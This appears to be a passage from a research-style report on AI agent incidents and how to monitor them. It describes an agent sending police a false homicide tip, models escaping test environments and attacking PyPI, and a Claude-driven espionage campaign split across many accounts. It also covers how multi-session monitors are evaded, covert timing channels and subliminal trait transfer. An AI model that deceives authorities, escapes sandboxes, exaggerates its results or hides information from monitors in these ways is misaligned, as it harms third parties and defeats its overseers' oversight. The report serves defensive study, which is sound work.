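The police department said the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, but did not explain why it was marked. Officials found it in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them on October 7, 81 days after the tip was sent. Anthropic had taken 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

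Anthropic made the case public on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which models exploited basic software flaws or got around access restrictions, and describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal. That seems right for the tip, but only because it was marked as spam. Anthropic could not have learned the outcome from the model's transcript, because the model would have submitted the same words whether or not a detective then spent a day looking for the witness.

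The tip and the evaluation incidents call for different remedies. On the night of July 18, the transcript already contained everything needed to recognise the tip as false. A reader checking whether the agent was telling the truth could have caught it immediately, but Anthropic had no reader checking for that. In the evaluation incidents, the decisive facts were what the network was connected to and who had agreed to what. A reader could suspect the truth from the transcript, sometimes strongly, but had to inspect the network or ask Irregular to confirm it. Reading transcripts faster would therefore help much less with the evaluation incidents than with the tip.

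The large search may have been badly suited to finding the tip. It screened first for signs of internet access, which were normal in a test that used live webpages, and it reported only incidents at least as severe as the four already known. Its result therefore does not rule out that the tip was in the set.

### Reading the records sooner

Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, for the rest, the company generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but a poor way to find a rare one. Reviewing one run in a hundred leaves a 99% chance of missing a single bad run.

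Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by its most capable agents. Outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions, and must check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. That check takes far less work than any search for harms afterward. In January, trying to open one outside webpage from Irregular's machines would have shown that they were connected to the internet.

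The new rules also require each prompt to state what is off limits, as an instruction rather than a claim about the environment. This would probably have helped, but perhaps less than it appears. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope right before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start could be thousands of steps old by the time it mattered.

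None of these measures targets a polite, false message sent through a website the agent is allowed to use. For that case, Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to reduce what it calls persistence, where a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic says most of the reported cases fit that description. The tip fits it poorly, because the model faced no obstacle.

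Customers' agents need the live web, so this option is not available for them. Late review is still useful in their case because investigators can search old transcripts for harms nobody had considered at the time. Anthropic did not need to have foreseen the PyPI attack to find it in July. But late review cannot stop the harm, and it works only if the company keeps the transcripts until someone thinks to look for it.

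### Reports from the people affected

Outsiders had some of the evidence much earlier than Anthropic did. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package within about an hour, without access to the model's reasoning. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had accounts in its database with names like "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture-the-flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. The police had the tip. But none of them had an obvious way to connect their evidence with Anthropic. PyPI, for example, had only an account registered through a disposable e-mail service. Two of the three organisations from the July report had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third at the time.

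Shavit and colleagues suggested assigning each agent a unique identifier that links it to the party responsible for it. Software outside the model could attach a signed label to every web request, with the name of the developer or operator, a code for the run and an address for complaints. A website owner who received a strange submission could send the code to the developer, who could then open the right transcript without searching 481 million of them. The signature would stop an impostor from using a respectable company's name.

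Labelling might have worked well for the homicide tip. The website could have rejected labelled agents automatically, or a clerk could have reported the message in July. But someone would still have had to look in the spam folder, or a filter would have had to send labelled messages back to their source.

Identifiers would have helped less in the evaluation incidents. If Anthropic's gateway adds the label, traffic that leaves through a forgotten connection at a contractor has no label, and these models got out through such a connection. Mythos 5 also tried many e-mail providers before it found one that PyPI accepted, and a model that persistent might also look for an unlabelled route. Websites could reject every unlabelled request, but that would also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including some who send tips to the police.

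A label that changes with every run protects the user's privacy and lets the developer find that run's transcript. But a website that receives twenty small requests from twenty runs cannot tell from those labels alone that the requests belong to the same job. The label would also have to identify the customer or the larger task.

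## A harmful task divided among many sessions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers who had spread one espionage campaign over many Claude accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and counts roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group's software gave Claude Code small technical jobs that each looked legitimate, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

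Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first announced thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later.)

### How Anthropic found the campaign

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own account is less clear about whether the first alert required such evidence. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, when one of its automated systems triggered a human investigation (House Committee on Homeland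 Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Those systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and rules that search for known patterns, and either could have reacted to a single session. The company's report adds only that the sustained nature of the attack led to its detection.

Combining the evidence did matter afterwards. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them. They needed many sessions to see that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, stopped for lunch and took national holidays off, which helped Anthropic attribute the campaign.

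A list of the espionage group's techniques would not have singled it out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with other users among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, well above the median of 16, but several users whom Anthropic rated as low risk had used more than 30. Guru and colleagues gave the group the highest possible risk score because of how it chained the steps together.

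The report drew immediate criticism. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. He adds that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had to step in and how reliable the model's work was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, a security executive who did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, a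 prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would drive out open-source models.

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately. He also agreed that the operation had needed a lot of human work, especially to build the software that directed Claude. Most of the criticism concerns how new and autonomous the attack was, but a monitor has the same difficulty whether a program or a person divides the work. The missing detail matters more here, because without it outsiders cannot tell what set off the alarm or whether a better monitor would have raised it sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported that the campaign's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

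### A monitor that compares accounts

Monitors that judge one session at a time catch a smaller share of harmful tasks when those tasks are divided among sessions. Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, built a monitor that collects weak evidence from all accounts while the agents are still working.

When a request arrives, an ordinary monitor first reads it, together with the session so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second program, called an embedding model, then turns the same text into a vector, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system keeps its earlier traffic in clusters of similar requests, whichever accounts they came from, and each cluster has a centre that summarises its members' vectors. The new request goes to the cluster with the closest centre:

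$$j^\star = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le M} \langle e, c_j \rangle$$

Here *e* is the vector of the new request, *c<sub>j</sub>* is the centre of cluster *j*, and *M* is the number of clusters. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. For example, with two-number vectors, a request at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 against a centre at (1, 0) and 0.96 against a centre at (0.8, 0.6), so it joins the second cluster. If a request's highest score is below a set threshold, it starts a new cluster.

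The system stores each cluster's suspicious requests, without duplicates and sorted by score, and adds up the highest scores. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the stored requests score above a minimum, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the newest one. A single high-scoring request can also trigger this review.

Suppose the ordinary monitor raises an alarm at a score of 0.8, and a cluster goes to review when its four highest scores total more than 1.5. (These thresholds are invented; Brown and colleagues tuned theirs on separate data.) Four accounts each send one request, and the requests all fall in the same cluster.

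| Account | Score | Alarm at 0.8? | Cluster total | Review above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | No | 0.4 | No |
| B | 0.3 | No | 0.7 | No |
| C | 0.5 | No | 1.2 | No |
| D | 0.4 | No | 1.6 | Yes |

By the time the review begins, accounts A, B and C already have their answers, so part of the work is done. The monitor can still block D's request, and the provider can investigate the other accounts. A lower threshold would trigger the review earlier but would also flag more harmless clusters.

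The system compares each new request only with the cluster centres, which are far fewer than the stored transcripts. Comparing it with every transcript would take longer as the archive grew, and regrouping the whole archive for each request would take much longer still.

### What the pooled monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic. They mixed sessions from divided attacks on cybersecurity exercises with ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, using 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The larger mixture had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The attacks used two models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2, but the monitor received only the GPT-5.2 sessions. The researchers ran 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic.

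| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Pooled | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Both monitors and the reviews used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the improvement came from differences in the model's input.

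The pooled monitor also stopped attacks earlier. In the slowest cases (the 99th percentile) at the larger traffic ratio, it stopped an attack after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a single-session monitor. About 99% of user requests took roughly as long as they would under an ordinary monitor, and the rest had to wait for the second reading.

A campaign counts as caught here if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, which is a generous definition because an attacker who is refused once can try again from another account. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the pooled monitor would also refuse about 1,170 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. At a real provider, harmful sessions are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred, so nearly all the refusals would affect innocent users.

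Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of pooling shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Their published figures do not show by how much, because the figures come from different false-positive rates. The advantage probably shrinks because larger clusters contain more harmless requests that look suspicious by chance. Suppose one harmless request in a hundred scores 0.4. A cluster with 100 harmless requests will contain about one of these, but a cluster with 400 will contain about four, which is enough to trigger a review in the example above. The provider can raise the threshold, but then detecting a real attack takes more evidence.

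Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that an attack could be scattered over neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks a set of related clusters for each request. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the store too long and caused false alarms. Some testers planted fake approvals in their requests to mislead the model that reviewed them. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%.

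The testers' ordinary jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, also became easier to catch. People tend to try another version when one fails. The monitor grouped these versions together, so changing accounts did not help much.

### Accumulating evidence within one session

Most monitors that carry evidence forward do so only within a session. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the harm that such monitors look for by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every turn judged alone scores below the alarm threshold, and a score that accounts for earlier turns reaches its threshold. Their monitor tracks how far the conversation has moved from its stated purpose, how much sensitive detail it has revealed, and whether the model has begun to refuse less often.

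The test used 1,200 artificial conversations, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones of the same topic and length. Length matters because in CoSafe, an older collection, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect score.

A version of the monitor trained only on artificial conversations reached an AUROC of 0.919 on conversations written by people. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Qwen3Guard, a general safety model that reads the whole transcript, reached 0.997 on the same conversations, so reading the whole transcript may be enough when all the evidence is in one session. But a running score is available at every turn without rereading the conversation.

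In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, which covers 50 agent tasks, general-purpose models detected malicious intent with up to 86% accuracy from sequences of subtasks that looked harmless. Their accuracy fell sharply when unrelated, harmless subtasks made the sequences longer, and more capable models were not necessarily more accurate.

A monitor also needs a rule for how quickly to discount old evidence. *FinHarness (2026)*, a safety system for financial agents, keeps a running risk score with a decay factor of 0.7 per turn, so a suspicion of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.14 after three turns. The score stops decaying once certain warning signs appear in a session. *DreamGuard (2026)* combines a moving average, which preserves weak evidence that persists, with an average over recent steps, which responds to a sudden rise. Deciding how best to add up weak evidence is an old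 problem in intrusion detection.

These monitors would have helped little if each of the espionage group's sessions held only one piece of the work, because the running score resets to zero each session. In tests by Brown and colleagues, their monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

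Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a middle course of collecting evidence from all of one user's sessions. This catches a person who spreads a task over a month of separate conversations, without mixing one customer's text with another's. However, a group with many accounts can stay below the threshold on each.

### Harm assembled by cooperating agents

Sessions can also divide a harmful task when a company sets several agents to work together, each writing part of a result that a final agent assembles. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied attacks in which three harmless-looking pieces of text combine into a program that steals credentials. They proved a limit on any monitor that examines one piece at a time:

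$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \varepsilon$$

ε measures how different the attack's pieces are from ordinary ones. For any yes-or-no test of a single piece, the rate of yes results for pieces from attacks differs from the rate for pieces from harmless work by at most ε. A monitor of single pieces is such a test, so its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most ε. If ε is 0.02 and the company accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, no such monitor can have a recall above 7% per piece, however capable the model behind it.

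Splitting an attack does not automatically make ε small. When Hu and Wang simply split the attack on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the benchmark's own detector still reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Its AUROC fell to about 0.50 when no piece contained a clue of its own. A monitor given all the pieces joined end to end also scored about 0.50. A monitor that checked whether the pieces could fit together into one object separated the attacks from harmless work perfectly.

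Hu and Wang then ran the complete attack on four open models. With no monitor, or with one that examined single pieces, the attack succeeded in 58 to 100% of runs, depending on the model. A check that decoded the assembled program before it ran stopped every attack. But they had given this check the family of encodings to expect, so they present it as an upper limit on what a monitor could achieve, not as a product. Their main experiments also covered only three-piece attacks that took place within a single run and ended in code.

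These results help explain when Brown and colleagues' pooled monitor should work. In the example with four accounts, the requests scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so each contained a little evidence. If they had scored no higher than ordinary traffic, their total would also have been ordinary and would have triggered a review only by chance. The clustering also relies on similarity, and the parts of one attack need not resemble each other. Even a reviewer who saw all the parts together might not recognise the attack.

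An honest mistake is even harder to catch with a pooled monitor, which adds up suspicion scores across sessions. The agent that deletes a hundred customer records a night would get a score close to zero each time. Counting all the records deleted since the task began would reveal the problem much sooner.

### The price of pooling

Brown and colleagues do not discuss privacy, but their design clearly reduces it. The provider must keep users' requests and, when a cluster goes to review, show one model text from several people who do not know they are being compared. Because the provider selects suspicious requests to store, the innocent people affected will often be those whose work looks alarming, such as security staff testing their own company's network. To catch a campaign that lasts a month, the provider has to keep such requests for about a month.

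A more private system could work from vectors and scores alone, and keep the text encrypted under a separate key until a cluster passes its threshold. People would read less text, but the reviewer would still eventually need it. If a contract forbids the provider from keeping a customer's prompts, the provider must either change the contract or leave that customer out of the monitoring, which gives attackers a reason to seek the same terms.

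Grouping requests by similarity can also link unrelated users. The four accounts in the example could belong to one attacker, or to four students working on the same security assignment. The monitor refuses whichever request arrives when the total passes the threshold, so a fifth student might be refused because of what four strangers had asked. Brown and colleagues warned their reviewing model that the test policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive work. They also told it to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, which is sensible when the sessions belong to the same attacker but unfair to unrelated users.

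Before banning anyone, a provider can look for links that do not depend on the text, such as shared network addresses, payment details or working hours. Anthropic had such evidence in the espionage case, including the concealed network the group used to reach its accounts. Collecting this evidence takes time, but a live monitor has to respond within moments, so it would be fairer to use a cluster's total to delay a request or bring in a human reviewer than to close an account.

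Pooling evidence by user avoids most of this, but it depends on the account belonging to the person who uses it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who stole a company's key for using AI models and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks. A monitor that pooled evidence by account would have added the criminals' requests to the company's record.

A provider can pool only the data it has, so an attacker who spreads a task over several companies' models leaves each company with a fraction of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, saw only the group's use of Claude. In his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said Anthropic had shared technical indicators with other AI companies under agreements to exchange threat information, and he called for stronger channels between the companies and the government. At the same hearing, Representative Shri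 Thanedar urged Congress to extend a law, due to expire the next month, that gives companies privacy and liability protection when they share such data.

Indicators are available only after someone recognises an attack. To combine weak evidence before then, as the pooled monitor does, the companies would have to share scores and vectors for requests that are almost all innocent. They would also need to use the same embedding model so that the vectors could be compared. They would still miss work done by a model on the attacker's own computers. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the model that knew the full objective was gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and run privately.

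Even if an attacker divides the work among ten accounts at three AI companies, the scans and login attempts all reach the target's network, although the attacker can disguise where they come from. The target's login records would also show whether a stolen password had let anyone in. Claude often exaggerated its results during the 2025 campaign and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so a monitor that joined every transcript correctly could still have counted break-ins that never happened.

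## Information that leaves by a route the text does not show

An agent can give away a secret without writing any of it down. Suppose an agent knows a company's merger plans and is allowed to fetch public web pages. It could request a page early in the minute to signal a 1 and late to signal a 0, and anyone with the web server's log could recover the message from the request times. The transcript would list ordinary page requests. Pooling transcripts from many sessions would not help, because none of the requests would add to a combined suspicion score.

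Security researchers call a side channel a covert channel when the sender uses it on purpose. Other side channels leak information by accident, when the size or timing of an ordinary message depends on something private.

### Confining a borrowed program

The classic account of the problem is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program's owner never learns the data. Wrong answers give the customer evidence that the program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves nothing to notice.

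Some of the leaks on Lampson's list use storage. The program might save the data in a file that its owner can open later, much as OpenAI's agents left messages in a shared package store. Others use things that few people would think of as messages. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode a few bits of data in the amount. It can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed.

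In one of the examples, the borrowed program leaks data without writing anything, and it needs only permission to read a file. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The borrowed program can hold a file open to signal a 1 or close it to signal a 0, and an accomplice learns the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files serve as clocks, one to announce that a bit is ready and the other to confirm that the accomplice has read it.

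No one can tell from a single run, or from the bill for it, whether the program is leaking the customer's data. A charge of $14.37 may reflect only the computing time, or its last two digits may encode part of the data. To find out, the customer would have to change the data, run the program again and compare the bills.

Lampson proposes masking, which lets the customer decide what goes into every such channel. The customer fixes the bill in advance, as in a purchase order, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until the load matches what the customer specified. But someone must first list every channel, and Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. Masking may also require a lot of resources, so he suggests that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could limit the channels' capacity instead.

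### How fast a secret can leave

In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can get information through it with as few errors as desired. Suppose a program sends one binary signal per second and the receiver misreads each signal with probability *p*. The capacity in bits per second is then:

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the receiver never makes a mistake, the capacity is 1 bit per signal. If the error rate *p* is 0.5, the receiver does no better than guessing, and the capacity is 0. With 11% errors, the capacity is about 0.5, because the sender has to use roughly half the signals to correct mistakes. Adding noise therefore slows a leak but does not stop it unless the noise hides the signal completely.

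The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book, gives numerical guidelines for acceptable leakage through covert channels. It classes a channel of more than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because that was about the speed of an old computer terminal. It treats channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends that a system be able to audit the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

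The protection these limits give depends on the size of the secret. The table compares a 256-bit encryption key with the 6,200 records from the customer deletion, assuming 1,000 bytes per record and no errors.

| Rate | Orange Book guideline | Time to send the key | Time to send the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Above this, high | 2.6 seconds | 5.7 days |
| 1 bit per second | Below this, usually acceptable | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 19 months |
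| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Above this, auditable | 43 minutes | 16 years |

A slow channel is nearly useless for copying a database but adequate for sending a key, which may open the same database. Agents also run much longer on a single request than most 1980s programs did. The Claude runs that broke into real companies lasted at least 10 hours, which is long enough to send 14 keys at one bit every ten seconds.

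### What packet sizes reveal

The leak in Microsoft's Whisper Leak study was an unintended result of how chatbots send their replies. Chatbot providers usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so a longer word makes a larger packet. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can record the packet sizes and the time between packets.

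In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such an observer could identify a conversation's topic. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and used a language model to phrase the question in 100 ways. They sent each phrasing to each of 28 models 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no provider could answer from a stored copy. Then they trained classifiers on packet sizes and times, and tested them on 20 phrasings left out of training.

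The measure, AUPRC, combines recall with precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic. A perfect classifier scores 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. The lowest score for a model's best classifier was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the score was 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone.

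Real eavesdroppers would face far more unrelated traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an observer of 17 of the models could catch a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. They advise caution, and the sample does look too small to support the claim. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be one in 4,000. At that rate, an observer would get two or three false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations and have a one-in-five chance of catching the one about money laundering.

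The study also covered only one topic and single-question conversations. However, the classifiers kept improving as McDonald and Bar Or gave them more data, and an observer who watched the same person for weeks would have several conversations to judge.

Reading the reply could not reveal this leak, because even a complete transcript does not record how the provider split the words into packets or who could measure those packets. The model's explanation of the law might be accurate, polite and suitable for anyone, and the leak could still occur.

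McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | What the provider does | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adds text of random length to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injection | Sends dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

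Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Injection keeps the stream fast but doubles or triples the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose padding. Some other providers declined, and several never answered.

McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though better classifiers could bring it back. In Lampson's terms, these fixes lower the capacity of the channel without masking it. To mask it, a provider would have to send packets of one size at a constant rate, whatever the model was writing. Users would then get slower responses and use more bandwidth.

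### A preference hidden in numbers

Information can also leave a model through training data whose text shows no trace of it. Developers often train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

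*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual experiment in four steps. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love, say, cats, and ask it to continue thousands of lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal.

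Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended towards harmful behaviour, the student also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

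*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter removed between 23 and 38% of the number data in the original experiments. A reader can find almost no sign of the teacher's preference in the lists that remain. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, a replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), tested a simple classifier on lists from a teacher model that favored pandas. The classifier distinguished them from ordinary lists with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

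A more powerful classifier might do better, and some of the signal is statistical. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in the teacher's 10,000 answers. They then took answers from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. In small Pythia models, students trained on these altered answers acquired 40 to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's own answers. In OLMo models the figure was 5 to 36%, so most of the signal there must lie in something other than these frequencies. A slight excess of certain numbers across 10,000 answers can be enough to pass on some of the preference, but nobody would notice it by reading one answer.

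### Why a shared starting point matters

A toy model with two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how the transfer can happen. Suppose the numbers the model outputs depend on the sum *a* + *b*, while its preference for owls depends on *b* alone. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training the teacher to like owls moves it to (0, 0.1), which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. Training the student to match those numbers raises *a* and *b* equally, to (0.05, 0.05). The student's numbers now match the teacher's, and it has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls from data that never mention owls.

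Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a single small training step. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derives the same relation for training that minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs:

$$\langle d, \Delta \rangle \approx \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here Δ is the change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and *d* is the direction of the student's first step. *J<sub>x</sub>* describes how the outputs on training example *x* respond to small changes in the parameters, and 𝔼 averages over the examples. The right-hand side is an average of squared lengths, so it cannot be negative, and the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. The average is zero only if Δ has no effect on these outputs.

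The proof depends on both models starting from the same parameters. In a model that started from different ones, *b* might have nothing to do with owls, and matching the teacher's numbers would change something else. The proof also covers only the beginning of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that the student keeps moving towards the teacher over many steps, or when the teacher has moved far from its starting parameters.

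A further gap is that in most of these experiments the teacher gets its preference from an instruction, without any change to its parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that training on the numbers teaches the student a similar shift. When they undid the student's shift, over half of the acquired preference disappeared. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

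Weak transfer is still possible when teacher and student start from different parameters. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting parameters and had read their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of under one point. A few of those runs still showed large gains, up to 61 points.

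### How robust the effect is

Replications in 2026 confirmed the effect, but its strength varied between models. In the tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers. A student whose teacher had been told to favour Trump named him in about 78%. Ministral, a model of similar size, showed almost no effect with any trait.

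Nief and colleagues found that the student model's behaviour can depend on the exact prompt. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using prompts that began with a standard line introducing the model as ChatGPT. When the test questions began with the same line, about 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Without the line, 13% did, close to the untrained model's 9%. An auditor who tested without the line could easily conclude that nothing had been passed on.

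They also argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, an efficient training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia with all the parameters trained, so this conclusion is probably too strong.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they tested, such as a harmless fondness for wolves, were simple. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones. They trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model. Another student partly learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, though the text it trained on contained no names or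 French. In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. These probabilities hold more information than the numbers, so a person reading the numbers would have seen only part of what the student learned from.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden trait reached a student model through the judge's scores alone, so traits may be able to spread without any text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* offers some reassurance about what happens over several generations, when each student becomes the next teacher. Seven traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

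### What defenders measure or restrict

Output checks can also miss more ordinary leaks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on one small model in 480 runs and found that output checks missed 95% of the successful leaks. Network controls, such as a list of permitted domains, were considerably more effective.

A company can enforce such a list at a gateway that all of an agent's outbound traffic must pass through. The gateway refuses unlisted destinations and records where each connection went, when, and how much data it carried. These records can be revealing even if the traffic is encrypted. An agent summarising a web page should receive far more than it sends, so a large upload deserves attention whatever the transcript contains. The eavesdropper in Whisper Leak uses the same kind of evidence. The gateway has to sit outside the agent's control, and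 the list has to be short because a permitted destination can also provide a way out, as when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store they had permission to use.

A list of permitted destinations limits who can receive a covert message, because the receiver must be able to observe a permitted site, but it does not remove the channel. The gateway could release page requests in a batch at the end of each minute, which would erase the timing signal in the merger example but slow the agent down. The agent's choice of page would still carry information. If it can choose among 1,024 pages, each choice conveys ten bits, so 26 choices are enough for a 256-bit key. Restricting the agent's access to the key is therefore safer than trying to block every route out. Some systems also track where sensitive data go inside the agent's software.

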